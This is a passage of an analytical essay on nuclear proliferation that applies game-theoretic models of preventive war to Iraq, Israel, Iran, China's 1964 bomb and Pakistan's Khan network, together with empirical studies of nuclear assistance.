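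Iraq had destroyed its stocks without inspectors present and without keeping full records, so it could not later prove how much it had destroyed. When inspectors returned in November 2002, they found no stockpiles, but Iraq still could not account for all the anthrax and nerve agent it had once made. In the model, B can end all doubt by allowing inspections. Iraq could no longer do this, so the ambiguity in 2003 is poor evidence that Saddam wanted it.

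The 1995 order is hard to reconcile with a consistent policy of bluffing. But Saddam may have wanted the inspectors to certify enough for sanctions to end while avoiding a public demonstration that Iraq was defenceless. Spaniel, in his exchange with Debs and Monteiro, gives a simpler reason for the obstruction, which is that Iraq had repeatedly violated the terms that ended the Gulf War and the United States had responded only with occasional air strikes. On any of these accounts, Saddam could have misled the inspectors at some times and been unable to satisfy them at others. Showing that he was bluffing in the model's sense would require evidence of orders to preserve doubt, issued when Iraq could have removed it.

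### Israel's silence

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, a policy often called opacity. *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), a note on a seminar at Columbia University, calls Israel a particularly puzzling case. A state that wants to deter attack would seem to do better by showing that it has the bomb.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an armed B stays silent to avoid looking crazy. This could describe Israel before the 1967 war, when outsiders were unsure how close it was to a bomb. It fits Israel less well today because almost everyone believes the country is armed, so its enemies would learn nothing new from a display.

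Israel's silence now seems meant for other audiences. Baliga and Sjöström quote a newspaper explaining that an open deterrent could bring sanctions or encourage an arms race in the Middle East. Arab governments could more easily put off building their own bombs if Israel did not boast of having them. The United States could avoid choosing publicly between its ally and its policy against the spread of nuclear weapons. Historians believe that President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding in 1969 that Washington would stop pressing Israel on the matter if Israel did not test or announce a weapon.

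The formal model includes none of this, because A can respond only by attacking and there are no other states to provoke. Israel's case depends on whether an official statement would force other governments to act on something they already know. Modeling that would require a player that can tolerate an unacknowledged weapon but has to punish a state for admitting it has one.

Some writers think Israel's policy of nuclear ambiguity now weakens deterrence. *Iran, Israel, and the Risks of Nuclear War*, a 2026 commentary in JURIST, argues that Israel should replace it with "selective nuclear disclosure". Rivals do not doubt that the weapons exist, so disclosure would help only if they doubted something else, such as whether the weapons could survive a first strike.

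### Deterrence without a bomb

A state may also hope to deter attack by being able to build a bomb quickly. Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, distinguishes two ways this can work when everyone knows the state has no bomb. The state can threaten to build one if attacked, as a Yugoslav general did publicly in 1977. Or its enemies may fear that it would build and use one during a long war. Fuhrmann counts deterrence by doubt as a third form, but only for states that have no bomb, so he leaves out Israel after 1967.

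The first two forms concern what B will have later, whereas ambiguity concerns what it has now. The first two also require different behaviour towards inspectors than ambiguity does. Japan admits inspectors, and nobody thinks it has a bomb, but American defence intelligence estimated in 1999 that it could build one within a year. Japan loses no deterrence by being open, because its rivals can see how capable it is. A threat to arm if attacked also works only if the other side believes B will stay unarmed if left alone, which is harder to believe of a state that shuts out inspectors.

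The main weakness of the first two forms is delay. A may defeat B or destroy its plants before the bomb is ready, and a punishment that comes years later matters less to a leader who may be out of office by then. Fuhrmann therefore expects latent deterrence to work only if B is known to have plants that can make bomb material and has a great deal at stake. When B deters A by threatening to arm, B must also show restraint.

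Doubt about whether B has a weapon makes the delay before B could retaliate seem shorter, but it is also the form of deterrence most likely to provoke an attack. Before the ground campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Iraq might already have a bomb, but the coalition still launched the campaign in February. Iraq did not yet have a bomb, but it had started a crash programme that aimed to build one by April.

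### Iran's restrictions on inspectors

Iran tried latent deterrence for years. Zimmt (2026), in *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons*, writes that it sought the ability to build a bomb but refrained from building one, believing this would deter enemies without the consequences of having built a weapon. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) examines this strategy from October 2023 onward. During this period, Iranian officials threatened for the first time to build a bomb if enemies crossed certain lines. This may have restrained the United States at first, but during 2024 Iran's leaders increasingly saw the programme as a target, and it failed to deter the strikes of June 2025.

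The article treats this as a hard test for Fuhrmann's theory because all three of his conditions were arguably present. Restraint was the least clearly present of the three, because Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and its enemies had reason to doubt that it would stop there if they left it alone.

Iran has become more secretive since the strikes. In July 2025, its president signed a law suspending all cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the agency has had no access to key sites since the June strikes. The IAEA's estimate that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent dates from 13 June 2025. The agency cannot establish how much there is now or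 where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

Several analysts interpret this as strategic ambiguity. The subtitle of Zamirirad's *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel* (2026), a German study of Iran's changing nuclear doctrine, describes a move from calculated latency to calculated ambiguity. IRAM Center's *Iran's Suspension of IAEA Cooperation is a Political Gamble* argues that Iranian officials expect that openness would invite more strikes and that secrecy would preserve some deterrence. It quotes the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, as saying that "no one exactly knows" what happened at the bombed enrichment plant at Fordow.

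Iran gives a different reason. Its envoy to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the disruption of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran may also want to hide what survived, since an inspection report could help an enemy choose its next targets. It would have this reason for secrecy even if nobody suspected it of having a bomb.

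If Iran meant to deter attack by leaving rivals unsure whether it had a weapon, it failed to prevent the war that began on 28 February 2026. ELIAMEP (2026), a Greek research institute, argues that nuclear ambiguity became a reason for war instead of a deterrent. However, Iran's new restrictions on inspectors cannot explain the first strikes, because Iran imposed them only afterwards.

Baliga and Sjöström's model suggests why doubt protected Iran so poorly. Doubt deters A only if A fears that B can already use the weapon against an attacker. When A is unsure about B's stock of uranium, it has reason to fear a future danger but little reason to fear immediate nuclear retaliation, so c is small while the harm from leaving B alone remains large. Baliga and Sjöström note that a state partway to a weapon may be open to attack, even if a finished weapon would make it safe.

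Some Iranians have drawn a similar conclusion. Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader, said in October 2025 that if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defence minister, he would support building a bomb. In a study published by the Israeli institute INSS, Zimmt finds that the attacks have strengthened calls in Iran to reconsider its policy of stopping short of building a bomb.

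## China's bomb, 1960 to 1964: watching a programme and choosing when to strike

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 at Lop Nur, in the west of the country. American intelligence agencies had watched the programme for years, and two presidents had considered attacking it. American leaders knew that China was trying to build a bomb, but they did not know how close it was.

Bas and Coe model this kind of decision in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In their earlier work, the weapon arrives with some probability. In the 2016 model, B chooses whether to work on the weapon, progress comes in stages, and A sees only some of that progress.

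### A programme in two stages

The two stages might be making the material for a bomb and then building the bomb. In each period A either attacks or proposes a division of the benefit. If B accepts, it can work on the weapon, and the work does not reduce B's payoff. B completes the first stage with probability ε per period, and if it does, it finishes the weapon in the same period with probability λ. Once B is in the second stage, it finishes with probability λ per period. Before A's next decision, A learns B's stage with probability σ and otherwise learns nothing. Everyone can see a finished weapon at once, for example because B tests it.

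The analysis starts from the point where B has the weapon. As in Bas and Coe's earlier models, the two sides then settle permanently, and A keeps p<sub>11</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>.

Suppose A knows that B is one step earlier, in the second stage. A faces the same choice as in the model of the Soviet bomb, with a constant chance λ of losing its lead, and attacks under the same condition. If A would tolerate B even at this stage, it never attacks, because a less advanced programme is less urgent to stop. B is then certain to get the weapon eventually.

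If A would attack a programme in the second stage, B still works on the weapon whenever it can, because without a deal A gives it nothing for holding back. A waits while B is probably in the first stage and attacks if it learns that B has reached the second. A may also attack on suspicion alone, after enough periods without news. Bas and Coe prove that each such period makes waiting less attractive to A.

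### How A's suspicion grows

Suppose that ε is 0.2 and λ is 0.4, and that A knows B is starting in the first stage. After one period, there is a 0.8 chance that B is still there, a 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 chance that it has the weapon, and a 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 chance that it is in the second stage. If no weapon appears and no intelligence arrives, A can rule out the second possibility. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something in the light of new evidence, the chance that B has advanced is then

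0.12/(0.8 + 0.12) ≈ 0.13.

A's estimate of the probability that B has advanced rises with each period without intelligence, because B has had another chance to advance. The lack of intelligence is not itself evidence of an advance, since A is equally likely to learn nothing at either stage. But B's continued lack of a weapon is evidence that it has not advanced, and this limits how far the estimate can rise. The estimate reaches 21 per cent after two periods without intelligence and 31 per cent after five, and it never exceeds 37.5 per cent.

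If the first stage is the easier one, the estimate has no such limit and rises towards certainty. With ε at 0.4 and λ at 0.2, it is 35 per cent after one silent period and 84 per cent after five. After a long enough silence, B has almost certainly passed the easy stage and is stuck in the hard one.

### Surprises, crises and mistaken attacks

This example is the same as the one used for the Soviet bomb, with war costs of 0.15 per side, except that B's weapon lowers A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.35 instead of 0.4. Waiting one period still gains A 0.35, but A now loses 2.85 in present value if B succeeds. If A expects no further intelligence, it attacks when B's chance of finishing the weapon in the coming period is above 0.35/2.85, or about 0.123.

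With ε at 0.2 and λ at 0.4, that chance is 0.08 if A knows that B is in the first stage and 0.4 if A knows B is in the second. After one silent period it is 0.122, which is just low enough for A to wait. After two it is 0.147, and A attacks.

*Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012), a dissertation with an earlier version of the model, describes four ways events can unfold. B may pass both stages quickly and surprise A, as the Soviet Union did in 1949. A may discover that B has reached the second stage and attack, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. A may hear nothing for so long that it attacks on suspicion. Coe's example of this is weaker, because he writes that Egypt attacked Israel in the 1960s, whereas Israel struck first in 1967. Finally, a long silence may lead to a crisis that ends when A learns that B is still in the first stage, after which A starts waiting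 again. Coe's example is Iraq in the 1990s.

All four can happen with the same two states and the same strategies, depending on luck in B's laboratories and in A's intelligence work. In this model, an attack is mistaken if B was still in the first stage, when A could have safely waited. The table shows the results for the example.

| Chance that A learns B's stage, per period | Silent periods before A attacks | B gets the weapon | A attacks | Share of attacks that are mistaken |
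|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 19% | 81% | 79% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 25% | 75% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 44% | 56% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 48% | 52% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 43% | 57% | almost none |

Better intelligence nearly eliminates mistaken attacks, but over most of the range of intelligence quality it also makes B more likely to succeed. A holds back each time a report indicates that B is still in the first stage, which gives B more time. The greater risk of discovery in the second stage outweighs this effect only when intelligence is already good. A still gains from every improvement because it fights fewer unnecessary wars.

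In Debs and Monteiro's model of the Iraq war, A makes mistakes because it does not know whether a programme exists. Here A is right about B's intentions and wrong only about the timing. Silence makes A more suspicious, whereas in their model it makes A less suspicious. Good visibility also no longer guarantees peace, because B tries to build the bomb however well A can see, so war remains possible even if A sees everything.

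### Why the same policy can deter one state and encourage another

B always tries to get the weapon in this model because trying costs nothing. If a programme had a cost, B would start one only if the chance of success, multiplied by the weapon's value to B, were high enough to justify it. A policy that raises the chance of success can therefore encourage a state to start a programme.

Whether it does so depends on how A would have treated that state. In the example, B's weapon would lower A's chance of winning to 0.35, and A attacks on suspicion. If the weapon would lower that chance only to 0.40, A would be patient enough to attack only with proof that B is in the second stage.

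| | B's chance of success if A attacks on suspicion | B's chance of success if A attacks only on proof |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (σ = 0.3, λ = 0.4) | 25% | 69% |
| Better intelligence (σ = 0.7) | 48% | 49% |
| Sabotage of the second stage (λ = 0.3) | 41% | 59% |

Better intelligence and sabotage both help the first rival and harm the second. Sabotage slows the first rival's work, but it also makes A see less urgency and wait through four silent periods instead of two, and B gains more from the extra time than it loses from the slower work. If sabotage lowered λ below 0.123, A would not attack even a programme it knew to be in the second stage, and B would be certain to succeed eventually.

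Missile defence makes B's weapon less useful, which raises A's chance of winning after B gets it. Raising that chance from 0.35 to 0.40 moves B from the left column of the table to the right, so B's chance of getting the weapon rises from 25 to 69 per cent, though the weapon is worth slightly less to B. Raising A's chance further, to 0.45, would leave B's at 69 per cent and only make the weapon less valuable, which could discourage a state from starting a programme. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017), a summary of the article, concludes that governments should judge each policy by its likely effect on each potential nuclear state.

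Bas and Coe got some of these results from numerical simulations, and changes to a policy can have different effects. A small amount of sabotage, for example, may not change how long A waits, in which case it only lowers B's chance of success. To predict the effect, a government would need to know how close its rival's enemies were to attacking.

### What Washington knew about China's programme

Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to trace what American officials knew and what they considered doing. Mao Zedong had authorised a full-scale programme in January 1955. The Soviet Union helped at first but began to withdraw its support in 1959. American satellites and spy planes, some of the latter flown by pilots from Taiwan, gradually found the main sites. The forecasts of a first test changed as follows:

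| Date of estimate | When analysts expected a first test |
|---|---|
| December 1960 | Most probably in 1963 |
| April 1962 | Early 1963 at the soonest, but probably after 1963, perhaps by several years |
| July 1963 | Early 1964 at the soonest; with normal difficulties, later in 1964 or in 1965 |
| August 1964 | After the end of 1964 |
| 15 October 1964 | Within six to eight months |

The test came the day after the last of these estimates. A forecast can keep moving back even when the analysis is sound. With ε at 0.2 and λ at 0.4, A at first expects B to need 6.5 periods, and after a very long silence still expects B to need about 5 more.

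A bomb can use either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and American analysts wrongly assumed that China would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers had in their first bombs. In 1963 they misidentified a plant at Baotou as a plutonium reactor, and in August 1964 they calculated that it could not produce enough material for a bomb before 1965. They paid less attention to the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. American arms control officials believed it had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages needed to make weapons-grade uranium, but the plant produced its first satisfactory material in January 1964. Radioactive debris from the test showed, to the surprise of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the bomb had used uranium.

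Bas and Coe's model has only one route to the weapon, and news about B's stage is always true. In the Chinese case, analysts were reassured by the apparently slow progress of a reactor that did not exist. Coe considers a case where A can receive false reports that B is in the first stage. Such a report makes A less suspicious, but A cannot rule out that B has advanced. The analysts partly allowed for this, warning in both 1963 and 1964 that China might have another source of material that they had not found.

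### Options for an attack

In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". That April the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon a list of ways to pressure China, including sabotage, a blockade, conventional air attacks on nuclear plants and a tactical nuclear strike. The Chiefs thought overt force unrealistic if the United States acted alone, because China might retaliate and the war might spread.

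In July 1963 a senior Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff for a plan for a conventional attack on China's nuclear plants. They finished it in December, but it required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well. US officials also discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach a site as distant as Baotou without the Chinese shooting down their aircraft.

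The first detailed civilian study of an attack, by Robert Johnson of the State Department, came only in April 1964, five months after Kennedy's death. Johnson warned that the United States might not have found all the important sites and that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Even a successful attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt its plants underground. In Bas and Coe's model, by contrast, victory ends the programme forever. With an annual discount factor δ of 0.95, an advantage that lasts five years is worth only 23 per cent of a permanent one, so the model greatly overstates what the United States could have gained.

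### The approach to Moscow

American officials repeatedly tried to involve the Soviet Union, which had quarrelled with China. The Joint Chiefs wrote that Soviet cooperation could be "the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence" by China. In the model's terms, Soviet cooperation would have lowered c<sub>A</sub>.

Kennedy raised China's programme with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at their summit in Vienna in June 1961, and Bundy raised it with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963. Neither showed interest. In July 1963 Kennedy instructed his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act to limit or prevent China's nuclear development, or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant a military strike. Khrushchev replied that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". He also had political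 reasons to refuse, since plotting with the United States against another communist state would have damaged him if the talks had leaked.

### Did Washington wait, or was it unwilling to attack?

The model fits the timing of American interest in an attack fairly well in 1963, when analysts thought a test might be only months away and officials ordered military plans and looked for allies. If American leaders had been waiting for the programme to near success, they should have become even more willing to attack in the late summer of 1964, when satellite photographs showed a test tower at Lop Nur.

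On 15 September 1964 the secretaries of state and defence, the head of the CIA and Bundy agreed that it would be better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". President Lyndon Johnson approved their advice the same day. The formal intelligence estimate still put the test in 1965 or later, but the advisers were not relying on it. Around this time the head of the CIA told America's European allies to expect a test within sixty days. On 29 September the State Department announced that a test might occur soon.

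China is therefore a better test of the waiting explanation than the Soviet Union, whose bomb surprised American leaders. In Bas and Coe's model, if A tolerates a programme it knows to be close to success, it would never have attacked that programme earlier. President Johnson's government behaved like this A. It also had further opportunities to attack after the test, because China was still far from being able to deliver its bombs. That winter, a panel Johnson had appointed to study the spread of nuclear weapons considered an attack on China's plants and did not recommend one.

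One likely reason is that officials had come to expect a smaller shift in power. In an earlier study, distributed in October 1963, Robert Johnson argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. China would be within range of American weapons but unable to reach the United States with its own. Even long-range missiles would not remove this "basic asymmetry", according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). In the example, if B's weapon lowered A's chance of winning only to 0.5, A would keep as much after the test as it could win by fighting before it, so A would have no reason to attack however close B was to testing.

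The Diplomat's title overstates the study's influence. Secretary of State Dean Rusk liked the study, and a White House staff member thought it reduced the incentive to attack. But Bundy still favoured further work on preventive action in early 1964, and he complained that a later summary "defused the issue too much". Burr and Richelson found that Kennedy probably never saw the study and that President Johnson received only short summaries. They give more weight to President Johnson's strong wish to avoid war with China, which also limited what he was willing to do in Vietnam. He was running for election that autumn as the candidate of peace.

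Kennedy might have decided differently. He died when analysts still expected the test in 1964 or 1965, so his failure to attack is consistent with waiting. But he had doubted that a raid would work, and he had not seen a careful study of the harm that could follow from one. We cannot tell from the record of 1964 what he would have done, because Johnson's White House judged both the danger of a Chinese bomb and the harm of a war differently.

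President Johnson's government might still have attacked under some circumstances. On 15 September his advisers rejected a unilateral attack but proposed asking the Soviet Union about joint preventive action. Ten days later Dobrynin told Bundy at a meeting that Chinese nuclear weapons had "no importance" for either of their countries. By August 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border and Moscow was threatening China's nuclear sites, but the new American president, Richard Nixon, had decided that a nuclear-armed China called for a new diplomatic approach.

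## Pakistan and the Khan network: when another state supplies the technology

China built its bomb with some Soviet help. About twenty years later, between 1981 and 1986, it gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, equipment for enriching more, and a weapon design. Iran, Libya and North Korea then bought nuclear technology from Pakistan through a network run by the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan.

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) calls such transfers sensitive nuclear assistance. The term covers help with designing or building a nuclear weapon, the supply of significant quantities of weapons-grade material, and help with plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. It excludes reactors, uranium mining, scientific exchanges and missiles.

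### A supplier enters the model

In the models described so far, B pursues the technology without outside help. A supplier is a third player with its own motives, and its help can raise λ in a single step, perhaps without A noticing.

In the example of the Soviet bomb with war costs of 0.15 per side, war is worth 13 to A, a settlement with an armed B is worth 11, and A attacks if λ is above 0.18. Suppose B's own scientists have a 0.05 chance of finishing the weapon each year, so A waits. Another state then sells B an enrichment plant, which raises the chance to 0.3. If A sees the delivery before B can use the plant, it attacks at once, and B would have been safer without the help. If A doesn't notice, it keeps waiting, and B has an 83 per cent chance of getting the weapon within five years, compared with 23 per cent on its own. By the time A finds out, its best choice may be to settle.

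A may also suspect help without being sure of it. While A waits, it receives the whole benefit this year. Next year it either settles with an armed B or is back where it started. The value of waiting, V, is therefore

V = 1 + 0.95 × [11λ + (1 − λ)V].

Waiting is worth about 15.6 to A if B has had no help and 12.3 if it has. Since war is worth 13, A attacks only if it thinks the chance that B has had help is above about 80 per cent. Otherwise it waits, and it becomes less suspicious each year that no bomb appears.

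A may also attack because it fears that a supplier will help B, even before any help has arrived. Suppose there is a 0.15 chance each year that a supplier will give B everything it still needs, too quickly for A to react. B's total chance of getting the weapon that year is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.19, which is just above the threshold, so A attacks. If A were sure of seeing a transfer in time to react, it would wait.

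France's help to Israel came close to such a fait accompli. From 1959 to 1965 France built a large reactor and a plutonium plant at Dimona, gave Israel a weapon design and trained Israeli scientists. The United States opposed an Israeli bomb, but Kroenig writes that it had few options left by the time its intelligence agencies recognised the extent of the programme.

A could instead try to stop the supplier. In the example, waiting is worth 15.6 to A without the supplier's help, but help that A can see forces it into a war worth 13. A would therefore give up as much as 2.6 to prevent the sale, which is more than the whole disputed benefit for two and a half years. Whether the supplier would accept such an offer depends on why it is helping.

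### How Pakistan got the bomb

In the early 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch engineering subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium that enriched uranium in centrifuges. These spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move towards the wall. Khan had access to centrifuge designs and translated technical documents about them. After India tested a nuclear explosive in May 1974, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister offering his help. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and a good knowledge of which European companies made the parts. From 1976 he ran an enrichment project at Kahuta, near Islamabad. A Dutch court convicted him of attempted espionage in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not properly served him with a summons.

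Pakistan took years to build a bomb, even with Khan's designs. Chinese technicians stayed in the country until its enrichment plant was fully working, and Pakistan would probably have had great difficulty designing its weapon without the Chinese design. Kroenig dates the first assembled weapon to 1990, fifteen years after Khan left the Netherlands, though other accounts put it several years earlier. Pakistan first tested in 1998.

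India was the declining state, A, in this case. Indian planners reportedly considered bombing Kahuta in the early 1980s, but India did not attack, and in 1988 the two governments agreed not to strike each other's nuclear plants. India held back partly because Pakistan could have bombed Indian reactors in return, including those close to Bombay, which would have raised A's cost of war. The United States also wanted to stop Pakistan and knew by 1983 that China was helping it. But Washington needed Pakistan's cooperation against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, so it did not press Pakistan hard enough to end the programme.

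### What the network sold

Khan had learned to buy centrifuge parts from private companies while evading export controls. He later used similar contacts to sell centrifuge technology, with a trading hub in Dubai and workshops in several countries, including one in Malaysia.

| Buyer | What it received | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Centrifuge designs and sample parts from 1987; in the mid-1990s, parts for about 500 machines and drawings of a more advanced model | Enriched uranium in a full cascade of linked centrifuges in 2006 |
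| Libya | From 1997, 20 complete centrifuges and parts for about 200 more; later two advanced machines, uranium gas and a weapon design | Enriched no uranium; gave up its programme in December 2003 |
| North Korea | About two dozen centrifuges, according to Pakistan's president Pervez Musharraf | Tested a plutonium bomb in 2006; showed American visitors an enrichment plant in 2010 |

The network's trade with Iran remained largely hidden for about fifteen years. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz, and inspectors who went there in 2003 found machines that resembled Pakistan's. American and British intelligence had been watching the network, and in October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy. It was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. The Libyan government was already negotiating with London and Washington,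 and two months later it announced that it would give up its weapons programmes. The documents it handed over included the bomb design. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, saying that he had acted without the government's approval. Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, President George W. Bush proposed in 2004 that the main nuclear suppliers stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that did not already have it, but the suppliers could not agree.

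### Why designs are not enough

Libya bought much of what a weapons programme needs but enriched no uranium in six years. Many of its centrifuge parts were still in crates when inspectors arrived, and its large order of advanced centrifuges had come without rotors, the thin cylinders that spin inside the casing. Libya's failure is weaker evidence against the usefulness of such purchases than it seems, because Libya gave up while deliveries were still under way and had strong political reasons to do so, above all its wish to end its isolation.

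A common explanation for slow progress is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice and cannot fully write down. The rotors in a centrifuge plant move at about 300 metres per second, roughly the speed of sound, and inexperienced engineers often cannot keep them from crashing. Between 1981 and 1991 Iraq tried centrifuges and three other enrichment methods before it settled on separating uranium with electromagnets. It spent many billions of dollars and did not get a bomb.

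The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons design depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the ability to do it could be lost if designers stopped working. They pointed out that even copying an existing bomb has been slow. The Soviet Union took four years after Hiroshima, with the help of spies, and Britain took more than five after deciding to build a bomb, although British scientists had worked on the American one. But these programmes also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, so the delays reflect more than the difficulty of acquiring tacit knowledge.

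The political scientist Alexander Montgomery concluded that states receiving nuclear help will still struggle without deep experience of their own. Kroenig replies that suppliers can pass on experience as well as equipment, as China did by sending technicians to Pakistan. The two positions are compatible, because Pakistan received hands-on help from people who had built nuclear facilities, whereas Libya received mostly goods.

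Other research suggests that states can acquire the skill themselves. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) cites Scott Kemp's finding that a country with fairly modest technical abilities could build and run gas centrifuges without foreign help. Most countries that developed them on their own did so undetected. Iran took almost two decades to get from its first purchase to its first working cascade, but a few years later it had thousands of centrifuges. A lack of tacit knowledge therefore seems more likely to delay a determined state than to stop it.

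In the model, a delay of this kind can decide whether A should fight. If designs and crates of parts raise λ from 0.05 to only 0.12, A should continue to wait. But if A treats them as equal to a working plant and puts λ at 0.3, it will attack unnecessarily. (A stolen AI model is different, because a thief with enough computing power can run it without knowing how to build one.)

### Why a state would help another get the bomb

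Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, argues that states supply nuclear technology mainly for strategic reasons rather than for money, which was the usual explanation. A new nuclear state mainly constrains countries that could otherwise invade it or threaten to. In a 2010 talk, Kroenig adds that such countries also risk being drawn into regional crises, and that their promises to protect other states lose value as those states get weapons of their own. A country too weak to invade the recipient loses little, and may gain if the weapon constrains a stronger enemy.

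The theory makes three predictions. A state is less likely to give sensitive assistance the more powerful it is relative to the recipient. It is more likely to do so if the two share an enemy, and less likely if it depends on a superpower for protection, since superpowers oppose the spread of nuclear weapons almost everywhere. Kroenig tested these predictions on states able to supply the technology and the non-nuclear states that might have received it, from 1951 to 2000. The strategic factors mattered most, and economic need and trade had little influence, according to *Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance*, a summary by IGERT, the training programme that supported the research.

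The historian Wellerstein (2012), reviewing Kroenig's book, finds the theory convincing for France and Israel, where archives are open. France regarded Egypt as an enemy because of Egypt's actions in Algeria, and an Israeli bomb would complicate Egypt's plans. China and Pakistan likewise shared an enemy in India. Soviet help to China fits less well, because the Soviet Union was stronger than China and had a long border with it, so under the theory it should have been among the least likely suppliers. Kroenig answers that in 1958 Moscow feared an American attack on China and wanted to strengthen China's defences.

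Pakistan is the most disputed case. Kroenig treats the Khan network's sales as state policy because heads of state and army chiefs actively supported them. Wellerstein accepts that senior officials were involved to some degree but doubts that Pakistan had one strategy, since its government was divided. He also points out that a sum too small to matter to a state may be very tempting to an individual, so data on national economies cannot rule out greed as a motive.

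What A can do depends on which explanation is right. If Pakistan's government wanted to constrain the United States, Washington had to change that government's interests, for example by offering it protection. If Khan and some officials were selling for profit, Washington needed export controls and police work, and no concession to Pakistan would have stopped the sales. Both may have been true, with different people approving the sales for different reasons.

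### Whether recipients are more likely to get the bomb

Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* tests the effect of assistance using data on 156 countries between 1945 and 2000. Twelve received sensitive assistance, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had the bomb by the end of the period. Six of the other 144 also got it. North Korea, another recipient, tested a bomb in 2006. Pakistan had helped it with uranium enrichment, but the bomb used plutonium from North Korea's own reactor.

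This comparison could mislead if recipients were also richer or in more danger than other states. Kroenig therefore uses a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies a state's risk of acquiring the weapon at any given time. The model controls for income, industry, rivalries, nuclear-armed allies, type of government and trade.

| Sample | Estimated effect of assistance on the risk of getting the bomb |
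|---|---|
| All 156 countries | 8 times as high (+711%) |
| 18 countries with weapons programmes | 4 times as high (+338%) |
| 48 countries, with recipients matched to similar non-recipients | about 13 times as high |

These estimates are very uncertain. The standard error for all countries implies a 95 per cent range from about 2 to 28 times, and for countries with weapons programmes from barely above 1 to 17 times. The result remains statistically significant if Kroenig removes any one of China, Israel and Pakistan from the data, but not if he removes any two. He says this is unsurprising, since only one recipient that got the bomb is then left.

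The effect of foreign help is also hard to separate from a government's determination. A government that badly wants the bomb will look harder for a supplier and work harder on its own. Matching compares recipients with non-recipients that have similar incomes or rivalries, but it cannot ensure that they are equally determined. The estimate for countries that already had weapons programmes handles this problem best, and it is the smallest of the three. Domestic industry seems to matter more than foreign help. Countries that made steel and had a large electricity supply had about thirty times the risk of those that did not.

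Kroenig's definition of sensitive assistance limits how far his results apply to preventive war. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that France had supplied, and in 2007 it bombed a Syrian reactor that North Korea had probably helped to build. Kroenig's data leave out both transfers because reactors do not count as sensitive, although Israel found both reactors alarming enough to attack.

### Does civilian help spread weapons too?

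Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argues against distinguishing sensitive from harmless nuclear help. Using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, he finds that countries receiving peaceful help are more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete it, especially if they also face a security threat. This applies even when the help consists of training scientists or supplying research reactors. His case studies are India and Pakistan.

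When Kroenig added a variable for foreign help with building a research or power reactor, however, its estimated effect on getting the bomb was negative, and in some versions significantly so. He suggests that the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty may be working, with some countries giving up the chance of a bomb in return for help with peaceful uses.

Miller also doubts that civilian programmes lead to weapons. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries built, began or inherited power reactors and never pursued a bomb. Seventeen countries have pursued one since 1954, when the first power reactor began to supply electricity. The energy programme came first in only five of them, and only Argentina had a working power reactor when it began pursuing a bomb. Miller compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000 and found that those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to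 start a weapons programme. But there were so few weapons programmes that the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

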